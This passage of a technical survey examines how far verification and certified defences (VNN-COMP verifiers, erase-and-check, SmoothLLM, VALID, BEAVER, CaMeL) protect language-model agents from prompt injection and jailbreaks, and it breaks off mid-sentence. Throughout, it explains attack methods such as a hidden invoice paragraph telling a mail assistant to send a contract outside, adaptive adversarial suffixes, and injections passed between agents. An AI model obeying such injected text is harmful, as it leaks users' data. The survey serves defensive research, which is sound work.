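The best evidence of what current verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and most teams chose a machine with one graphics processor and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.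 Time limits were short, for example 20 seconds for a text classifier, 100 seconds for small transformers and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This is an impressive result, but the share depends on which instances people submit. Almost a third of them, 1,080, concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights each. The sizes of some of the networks put the figure in context:

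| Benchmark | What the network does | Weights | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifies images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Generates images and checks them | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

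VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, but it contributes only 18 instances, and some of these allow only one pixel to change. The cGAN benchmark includes a transformer, but only five input numbers vary, each within a small range.

The ViT benchmark is the closest to a language model. Its transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and they use a simpler operation in place of layer normalisation. They classify about 60% of images correctly. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, is about 100,000 times as large.

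Even for image classifiers, it is easy to find properties that are hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, took six networks trained specifically to be easy to verify and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 5% of them overall and on 14% for one network. Such training also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, one of these networks classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0% for ε = 2/255. Another, which he trained for ε = 8/255, classifies only 57.2% correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%.

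A proof also depends on the verifier working correctly, and verifiers have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, produced 94 results that the organisers recorded as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its author blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

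### Why transformers are harder to bound

Three operations in a transformer cause most of the difficulty, and two of them are in the attention step. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a token's key gives that token's score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

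Softmax is hard to bound tightly because each weight depends on all the scores. Suppose two tokens both have scores between 0 and 1. The second token's weight is e^(s₂)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)), which is largest, about 0.73, when s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a numerator of at most 2.72 and a denominator of at least 2. Its upper bound on the weight is therefore 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1.

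The product of query and key is hard to bound because both factors can change at once. If the query is x and the key is −x, with x between −1 and 1, their product is −x², which is never positive. Interval bounds treat the two factors as independent and so allow values up to 1. Linear bounds cannot match a product exactly either.

Layer normalisation, the remaining operation, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. Dividing by a small spread magnifies small differences. Leaving the learned scale and shift aside, (0.1, 0) and (10, 0) both become roughly (1, −1), while (0, 0.1), which is close to (0.1, 0), becomes roughly the opposite, (−1, 1). If the input set allows the spread to come near zero, the verifier can establish very little about the result.

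In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) improve the verification of attention by solving the softmax part exactly, provided that the verifier has only a separate interval for each score. The weighted average is lowest when the tokens with the lowest values have scores at their upper limits and the others have scores at their lower limits. The verifier only has to find the cutoff between the two groups, so with K tokens it checks K + 1 combinations instead of 2ᴷ. They also prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound from these intervals alone.

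The tests used small networks that classify handwritten digits. On the task of telling 0 from 1, with 16 tokens and changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the method certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits, it certified only 1.2%, compared with 0.1%. It also certified fewer cases as inputs grew longer. On synthetic attention problems with ε = 0.02, it certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. The mail assistant's invoice would have hundreds of tokens. These figures partly reflect how sensitive the test problems are, since a verifier cannot certify a case in which a change alters the answer. The method is exact only for the softmax step, and the bounds for the rest of the network are as loose as before.

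Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi blame softmax attention for the difficulty of verifying transformers. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) traces the difficulty more precisely to the product of query and key. If the query is fixed, a computer can quickly find the exact worst case for one attention head. If the query and a key both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once the scores can move by a moderate amount, between about 1.1 and 2, no fast algorithm can always get within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. The two papers are compatible, because fixing an interval for each score removes the part that Ataei proves hard. The theorem shows that some heads are intractable, but it doesn't show that the heads of a trained model are. However, an inserted instruction is meant to change what the model attends to, so it may well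 move the scores by at least the amount the hardness result requires.

Ataei also offers a better approximation, whose error shrinks with the square of the radius. On the attention heads of GPT-2 small, it was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN. However, it is slow, with a median time of over six minutes for one head processing 13 tokens, and the model has 144 heads. The bound covers only one head at a time, so it does not establish what the model will write.

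Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further into the network, with certificates for BERT-tiny, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (355 million weights). Most of these certificates concern attention, for example that the same token keeps the largest attention weight for every input in the ball. They can reveal differences between attention heads. Earlier research had given two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small the same role, spotting repeated names, but at a radius of 0.0005 the certificate held for one head on all 60 test sentences and for the other on only one sentence.

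The guarantees become weaker beyond the first layer. For several layers together, Zhang and colleagues estimate the approximation error by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, because the fully proven limit is much looser. They describe all their results as sound, but sampling can miss the worst case, so these results are not strict proofs. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. On GPT-2 medium, the method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41.1% of samples. The same kind of search suggested that the property might hold in up to 90.9%.

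None of this proves how a language model will respond to arbitrary text. BlockCert, a framework for certifying transformers block by block, explicitly claims no guarantee that covers every input to a real language model.

### A ball around the embeddings is not a set of texts

The sets of inputs that verifiers handle do not match the texts an attacker can send, and faster verifiers would not change that. A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a fixed table. Because the word "contract" cannot be changed by 0.001 but the numbers in its embedding can, the standard input set for transformers is a ball around the embeddings of a given text.

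Suppose a verifier proved that the mail assistant responds in the same way to all vectors within 0.002 of the harmless invoice's vectors. Zhang and colleagues calculated that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another. A region that small contains infinitely many lists of vectors, but the invoice is the only text in it. Because the attacker can send only text, the proof would cover just one message for the purpose of stopping hostile email, and the developer could have tested that message directly.

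Increasing the radius until the ball contains other tokens doesn't solve the problem. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "accept" and "decline", tend to have nearby embeddings. The assistant should respond differently to "accept the offer" and "decline the offer", so the property would be false for a ball that contains both. A paraphrase that reorders the sentence has the same meaning but puts different words in most positions, so it may lie far outside the ball.

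A ball is even less suited to inserted instructions, because it contains only inputs with the same number of tokens. If the invoice has 200 tokens and the hidden paragraph adds 60, the attacked message isn't in any ball around the clean one, however large. The developer could reserve 60 blank positions, but the ball would then have to be large enough to reach from the blank to every token in the vocabulary, so it would hardly restrict what those positions could contain.

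A whole sentence can also be represented by one vector, which makes its length irrelevant. Casadio and colleagues did this for safeNLP, the text benchmark in VNN-COMP. They took sentences from two sets, one about whether a chatbot admits to being a machine and one about medical questions, and produced variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rewrite it. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turned every variant into a vector, and they drew the smallest box containing those vectors. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

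This box follows meaning better than a ball around individual tokens, and the mail assistant's filter could work in the same way. But the proof covers only the 4,000-weight classifier. Nobody has proved anything about Sentence-BERT, which determines where each message lands. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. Zhang and colleagues face the same limitation when they build an input set from five paraphrases, because a sixth may not belong to it.

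Verification cannot prove a property that a network lacks, and a full-size language model may lack the properties its developers want. Testers keep finding messages that hijack such models. If a perfect verifier checked whether any possible email could trigger an unrequested send call, it would probably return a counterexample, which would be a working attack. A developer could then use that attack to improve the model.

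### Reasons for optimism

Verifiers have improved quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, reports that eight teams entered and the main track had 16 benchmarks. A year later, there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is particularly encouraging. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. If AI can produce a competitive verifier this quickly, engineering may soon stop being the main constraint, but faster engineering would not change the complexity results or supply a missing specification.

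Proofs about small networks are also useful in their own right, and some cover far more than tiny changes to one example. The Cersyve benchmark tests whether a controller's safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits, with each state described by two to six numbers. This is feasible because there are few inputs and the specification is clear. For language, Casadio and colleagues suggest placing a small verified network in front of a larger model to screen its inputs. In the mail assistant, such a filter could miss some attacks, but its developer could prove how it behaves on precisely defined sets of vectors.

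Finally, text might be easier to handle than a ball, because it consists of separate tokens. Ataei shows that if each token may be replaced only by candidates from a list, a computer can efficiently find the exact worst case for one attention head, even when the query varies. With 100 tokens and five candidates each, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible texts, but the method computes only about 2,500 scores. In a full transformer this works only for the first layer, because after that each vector depends on many tokens. Even so, a list of permitted replacements describes actual texts that an attacker could send.

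## What do certificates for text inputs cover?

Some of the earliest certificates for text cover replacing words with others from a fixed list. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan, Göksel and Liang (2019) let an attacker replace any number of words in this way and proved, for individual texts, that no combination of replacements changes the label a classifier assigns. The proof uses interval bounds. Suppose "forward" and "mail" can replace "send", and one entry of the word vector is 0.4 for "send", 0.5 for "forward" and 0.3 for "mail". The verifier lets that entry range from 0.3 to 0.5 and bounds the outputs the network could produce. These ranges also include vectors that belong to no word, but a successful proof covers every text that the list allows.

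The hidden paragraph in the supplier's invoice is added text, so certificates for synonym substitution do not cover it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection for jailbreaks in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Certificates for word substitution assume that the attacker wants to make small, inconspicuous changes, but a jailbreaker can append a string longer than the original request. Bounding every layer is also impractical for a large language model. The methods below do not analyse the large model's weights, and most of them prove something about a simple procedure that runs around the model.

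### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check method protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The attacker takes a harmful request that the filter flags and appends tokens, often gibberish, so that the filter labels the longer text safe. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the text if the filter flags any of these versions.

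If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the versions is P itself. The filter flags P, so the procedure rejects the attacked text. This holds however the attacker found the extra tokens and however the filter works inside, as long as the filter flags P on its own.

A developer can therefore find the certified detection rate without running any attacks, by counting how many plain harmful requests the filter flags. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Meta's language model Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests in its test set. The certificate adds a lot here because the DistilBERT filter is easy to fool without it. An automated attack reduced the filter's detection rate to zero by adding only 12 tokens.

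The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Here n is the length of the text that arrives.

| Where the attacker adds up to d tokens | Versions to check | With n = 260 and d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | roughly n × d | 5,011 |
| Scattered anywhere | every way of erasing up to d of the n tokens | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions, which still caught more than 90% of attacks with 20 added tokens. But this shortcut provides no certificate, since P may be among the skipped versions.

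Every extra check is also another chance to reject a harmless text. Erasing one word, for example, turns "Do not send the contract" into an order to send it. In the tests, DistilBERT accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens, although Llama 2's performance fell with much shorter blocks. Real mail would probably cause more false alarms, because the safe prompts came from ChatGPT and DistilBERT's training data included shortened versions of safe prompts.

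The certificate does not cover paraphrases. Suppose P is "Send the latest contract to this address" and the attacker writes "Please forward the newest agreement to the mailbox below". Erasing tokens from the second sentence cannot produce P, so the filter may flag the paraphrase, but there is no proof that it will. Replacing even one word of P also makes the certificate inapplicable, because erasing the new word does not restore the old one.

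For the mail assistant, the harmful text is the hidden paragraph, and the visible invoice above it counts as the added tokens. If the paragraph has 60 tokens and the invoice has 200, d must be at least 200 for one of the checked versions to be the paragraph alone. That requires 32,101 checks for one message, and the certificate no longer covers the message if the attacker makes the invoice one token longer. The filter would also have to flag the paragraph on its own, but a request to send a document to somebody is not harmful in itself, and Anna's mail contains a legitimate one.

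### Random changes and a majority vote

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to disrupt the attack rather than recover the original request. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each and runs the language model on every copy. A judge program labels each response as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a response that agrees with the majority. The method suits attacks such as GCG, an automated search that adjusts a suffix token by token until the model complies. These suffixes are usually gibberish, and changing a few characters often stops them from working.

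Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one randomly changed copy. The defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of the copies, which happens with probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With three copies and α = 0.8, this is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the vote improves on a single copy. With α = 0.4 it is only 0.352, so the vote makes things worse.

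Nobody can calculate α for a large model, so the certificate assumes that the attack suffix is k-unstable. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that, under this assumption, we can find a lower limit for α by counting how often random changes affect at least k of those characters.

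Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion weights each, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate levelled off above zero. They therefore propose a weaker assumption: once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. If the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes M characters, then

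α ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over all i from k to the smaller of M and s.

In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. The example uses k = 6 and ε = 0.05. On average, 10 of the changes fall in the suffix, and the chance that at least 6 do is 97.8%. This gives α ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. With ten copies, and so ten runs of the model, the formula gives about a 2 in 100,000 chance that the defence fails.

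This figure is only as reliable as the estimate of ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated ε by fitting a curve to the success rates of GCG and PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. The curve averages over many attack prompts, but the formula needs a value that holds for the particular suffix being used. If one suffix in 20 survived every change and the others always failed, the average would be 5%, but no number of copies would stop the one that survives. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can look for such suffixes. For a suffix with ε = 0.6, the defence's guaranteed success rate with ten copies drops to about a third. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the random copies from their threat model, though they acknowledge that attacks developed on a stand-in model are possible in theory.

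The hidden paragraph in the invoice is plain English, which a language model can usually follow even with one character in ten wrong, so there is little reason to expect the paragraph to be unstable in either sense. The judge program would also have to recognise a bad response, which for the mail assistant means deciding whether the owner authorised the send call.

Typing errors damage harmless prompts too. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, therefore repair each changed copy before the model answers, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or translating it. They also prove that a vote of this kind succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

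α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For ten copies and a success rate of 95%, the bound requires α to be at least 0.887. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact formula above shows that α = 0.70 is enough. Neither condition determines α for a new attack. The repair step tries to restore a text's meaning, so it would presumably also restore the courteous notice about the outside auditor.

Hiding tokens instead of changing characters can avoid assumptions about how fragile an attack is. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which each copy of the prompt shows the model only v randomly chosen tokens of the user's text, along with the developer's fixed template. The model classifies each copy as one to refuse or one to answer, and the majority decides. If the attacker has replaced R of the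 n tokens, the attack doesn't affect copies that show none of the replaced tokens. The share of such copies is C(n − R, v) / C(n, v), and the attacker can influence only the rest. The attack therefore cannot change the result if the majority exceeds one half by more than the share the attacker can influence.

Suppose the text has 200 tokens and each copy shows 20. An attacker who replaces 6 tokens can influence 47.3% of the copies, so the certificate requires 97.3% of them to agree before the attack. An attacker who replaces 7 can influence more than half, and no certificate is possible. To certify a 260-token message against 60 replacements, each copy could show only two tokens, which is too few to judge an invoice. The certificate also compares texts position by position, so it covers replaced tokens but not inserted ones that shift the rest of the text.

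Cheng and colleagues print a weaker condition than the one above, which appears to be a mistake. If all copies agree before the attack, their condition grants a certificate whenever there is any chance of drawing an untouched copy. But an attacker who can influence 60% of the copies could change all of their votes and win. The paper's measured results don't depend on the formula. After Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 to work with partly hidden prompts, the success rate of GCG-style attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% utility on harmless requests.

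### A guide model that never reads the prompt

The certificates for erasing, changing and hiding text all cover limited changes to a given prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) restricts the model's answers instead, which gives a certificate that holds for every prompt. In one of its examples, a health service's chatbot should discuss only medical questions, even if a user finds a clever way to ask for help with tax fraud.

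Their method, VALID, uses two models. The large model L reads the prompt x and proposes an answer y. The guide model G is small, has learned only from on-topic text and never reads the prompt. It assigns each answer a probability G(y), which is relatively high for ordinary medical sentences and extremely low for a plan to cheat the tax office. If the answer has N tokens, VALID accepts it only when

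L(y | x) ≤ 2^(cN) × G(y),

where the developer chooses the threshold c. If VALID rejects the answer, L proposes another one. After T rejections the system declines to answer. The guarantee is:

For every prompt x, the system gives the answer y with probability at most T × 2^(cN) × G(y).

In each round, L proposes y with probability L(y | x). If that probability is above the limit 2^(cN) × G(y), VALID rejects y, so the user never receives it. Otherwise, the user's chance of receiving y in that round is at most the limit. There are at most T rounds, which gives the factor T. The attacker's prompt can change L(y | x) by any amount, but it does not affect G(y).

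For a 20-token answer with c = 4 and T = 1, the bound is 2^80 × G(y). If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1/512, G(y) is 2^(−180) and the bound is 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 1/8, G(y) is 2^(−60) and the bound is 2^20. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound does not restrict the on-topic answer, which is what the developer wants.

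This guarantee is strong because it covers prompts of any length and in any language, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, and the developer doesn't have to define an attack. However, it bounds the probability of each off-topic answer separately, and the probability of giving any off-topic answer is the sum over all of them. In the example, the sum for 20-token answers is at most 2^80 times the total probability that the guide gives to off-topic answers of that length. This bound is useful only if that total is below 2^(−80), and nobody can list all those answers to check.

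Emde and colleagues instead take a finite test set of off-topic answers and report the largest bound for any of them. They suggest a value of about 10^(−9) for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer from the test set per year. That is about 315 million requests per year, so even if every request were an attack, a given answer would appear at most about 0.3 times per year on average. But with 1,000 answers in the test set, the bound would allow up to 315 appearances per year in total.

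In the medical experiment, L was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and the guide had 184 million. The off-topic answers came from a set of general-knowledge questions. When Emde and colleagues allowed VALID to reject 10% of on-topic answers by mistake, the bound was below 10^(−10) for 95% of the off-topic answers in this experiment and two others. Getting it below 10^(−5) for every off-topic answer in the medical test set meant rejecting 15% of on-topic ones. The score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with the bound at 10^(−5), and to 47.7% at 10^(−10). The method also needs extra computation, since the developer has to train the guide and L may have to propose several answers, but running a small guide takes little compute.

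The guide doesn't read the prompt, so it cannot measure whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot whose answer "Once a year" is correct for a question about tax reports, but which might give the same answer to a user who asks how often to shower. They also expect a small guide will often fail to tell apart similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model on topic but probably cannot make it behave well within it. An attacker could also ask L to begin its answer with a string that raises the probability the guide assigns to it. The theorem also holds for such answers, but the test set does not contain them.

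Suppose the mail assistant's developer trains a guide on ordinary office mail and applies VALID to the messages the assistant sends. The assistant would be very unlikely to mail anyone instructions for a weapon. But office workers send contracts every day, so "The latest contract is attached" is a probable sentence, and VALID's bound on it is too high to keep the assistant from sending it. "The meeting starts at 5 pm" is about as probable as "The meeting starts at 3 pm", whichever is true. The guide might assign a low probability to an unfamiliar outside address, but it would do the same for a new customer's address. Most injections in the owner's inbox would be attempts to trigger an ordinary kind of action that is wrong on this occasion, which VALID cannot exclude.

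### Bounds on the replies to one prompt

Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and reason about all the replies the model could give. These replies form a tree, in which each branch adds one possible next token with its probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 possible replies of 32 tokens, but a tiny fraction of them often accounts for nearly all of the probability.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, cut the tree down before analysing it. At each step, their tool LLMCHECKER keeps the most probable tokens until they cover a set share of the probability or reach a maximum number. It replaces the tokens it leaves out at that step with an end state that carries their combined probability, and does not explore that state further. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach,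 then computes the exact probability that a property holds in the remaining tree.

One test measured how often Mistral-7B continues "The player won because" with more male than female terms. It covered the next five tokens and kept at most 15 tokens per step, aiming to cover 80% of the probability. The resulting tree had about 255,000 states, the computation took more than 13 hours, and the result was 3.65%. This number is exact only for the reduced tree. Keeping 80% at each of five steps can leave out 67% of the probability, or more if a step reaches the 15-token limit before covering 80%. A result of zero would therefore not show that the model never writes such a continuation.

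*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, accounts for the part of the tree it has not explored. It starts with an empty reply and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one. An oracle, which is any program that always gives the same verdict on the same reply, checks each finished reply. Suppose the replies that pass have a total probability of 0.85, those that fail have 0.05, and the unfinished ones have 0.10. The probability of a passing reply must then lie between 0.85 and 0.95. This range is certain, unlike a confidence interval, and it remains valid if the developer stops early. *BEAVER* also proves that no verifier that builds the tree by extending unfinished replies can resolve all replies above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

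The evaluation covered five models with 4 to 70 billion weights and 300 prompts per task, and took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity. A prompt counts as risky if the model violates the property with a probability above 10%, so a model can violate it in one reply out of ten on a prompt that counts as safe. In the toxicity task, Gemma-3-12B was proved risky on 281 prompts and safe on one, while Qwen3-4B was proved risky on 54 and safe on 142. In a task about insecure code, between 120 and 161 prompts per model remained undecided. The guarantee is also relative to the oracle, which for toxicity is another neural network.

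Harmful replies are hard to find when they are very rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) steers the search with a direction in the model's internal vectors that is associated with harmful text. The total probability of the harmful replies found is a lower bound on the true risk, even if the direction is inaccurate, because the direction only determines where the algorithm looks. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies in the paper's reported tests, so its lower bound was zero. The guided search proved that the risk for one prompt to a small Llama model was at least 4 × 10^(−7). It cannot prove that a prompt is safe, because it provides no upper bound on the risk.

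All three methods cover only the exact prompt that the developer analysed. BEAVER's bounds also assume the same weights, sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities, and a maximum reply length, which was 16 or 32 tokens in the experiments. The computation required grows quickly with reply length. For the mail assistant, a developer could take the supplier's invoice and bound the probability that the next tool call sends something to an outside address, because such a call may fit into 32 tokens. This would be a useful test before release, but the developer would have to repeat the calculation if the attacker changed one word of the invoice.

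Wadhwa and colleagues extended their result from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. They combined ordinary requests with a collection of jailbreak instructions, drew 300 combinations at random and ran BEAVER on each. In a task about private email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of all the combinations are risky. This is convincing evidence of danger, because an attacker can use any of those combinations. A low percentage would be weaker evidence of safety, because attackers can also use instructions outside the collection.

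## What can be proved about the software around the model?

All the certificates above depend on some property of a model, such as whether a filter flags a certain request or what probabilities a model assigns to its replies. A proof about the surrounding program need not depend on the model at all. For example, the contact-list rule holds whatever the model writes, because ordinary code enforces it.

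The code that enforces such a rule is called a reference monitor. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), the monitor intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, works out what state the call would lead to, and blocks the call if the policy forbids that state. The attacker may know the policy but cannot change or bypass it.

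A monitor can only enforce rules about things it can observe. The contact-list rule checks only the recipient's address. A better rule would also check where each part of the call came from. A model doesn't record that, so the software has to keep the owner's request separate from a stranger's email from the start.

### CaMeL, step by step

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system they designed to do this. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 idea of using two language models and letting only one of them act. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and extends it.

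Suppose the mail assistant's owner writes "Send Ben a summary of the supplier's invoice". The planning model receives this request and the descriptions of the tools, but never any mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```
invoice = read_message("supplier's invoice")
summary = reading_model("Summarise this", invoice)
send("Ben", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, executes the program line by line. It fetches the message, including the hidden paragraph, and stores the text as "invoice". It then passes this text to the reading model, which has no tools. The hidden paragraph may take over the reading model completely, but that model can only return text, which the interpreter stores as "summary". The last line sends the summary to Ben. No line sends the contract to an outside address or archives the invoice, and nothing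 in the message can add one.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity. It means that the agent's tool calls stay within a program determined only by trusted information, whatever text the message contains. It is weaker than noninterference because a plan may include conditions. If the owner wants Ben to hear about any invoice above €1,000, the supplier's text determines whether Ben gets a message, but it cannot cause any action the plan doesn't allow.

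A fixed plan does not protect the data inside the calls. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan reads a chat channel, uses the reading model to find Bob's email address there, and sends that address the time of a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel can try to make the reading model return a different address. If that succeeds, the plan would still run as written, but the message would go to the attacker.

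CaMeL therefore attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so a text that draws on one private document counts as private. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the tool, the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for the send tool might check that the recipient comes from the owner's request or the contact list, and that the recipient may read everything the text draws on. Ben passes the first check because the owner named him. If the owner had asked for a comparison of the invoice with the contract, the second check would stop the message unless Ben was allowed to read the contract.

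These policies check calls one at a time, as they happen, so a long plan can fail at its last step, after the agent has done most of the work. Some rules also concern the whole run, for example that a security agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite-state machine and use a model checker to examine every path through it before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The translation lets each loop run any number of times, so the checker may reject a safe plan, but it does not miss a violation that appears only after many repetitions.

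### What CaMeL costs

Independent tests have confirmed that CaMeL stops attacks and that it makes agents less useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on tasks from AgentDojo, using five models and an attacker that rewrote its injections based on which earlier ones had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models. DRIFT, which also restricts the agent's tool calls, lowered task completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

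Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model must fix its plan before the tools return any results. After an unexpected result, an ordinary agent can make another call, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allows for it. In some runs, an agent that could not find data for the requested period returned data for a nearby one, and the plan continued with the wrong data.

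To test security, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks per model. They used no policies, so only the fixed plans offered protection. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show any benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than the model's robustness, since other researchers have found successful attacks on every frontier model they tested. The argument for using CaMeL with such a model is that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried.

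### A gap between agents

All the attacks that remained under CaMeL succeeded because each agent treats the instructions it receives as trusted, even though they may contain untrusted text passed on by another agent. In one experiment, the user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent and the database agent both followed their plans. The main agent then wrote "Send this summary to Julie" and inserted the summary, including the injected instruction. The notification agent treated this whole text as the user's request, so its planning model included an email to the attacker in its plan.

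Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system has at least two agents, one tool that returns untrusted data, and agents flexible enough to pass results to each other, then some user request lets untrusted data determine an agent's plan. Their remedy resembles parameterised queries. An agent that calls another must send the instruction and the data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded against any of the five models, but scores on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

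### Relative security

CaMeL needs policies that specify which information flows are acceptable. Dongol's relative security instead derives these from the task, counting a leak against an agent only if the same agent could not have leaked the same information without obeying an injection.

To make this precise, let s and s′ be two possible values of the owner's private data. The attacker can tell them apart if the same incoming mail makes the agent send different messages under s and under s′. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if

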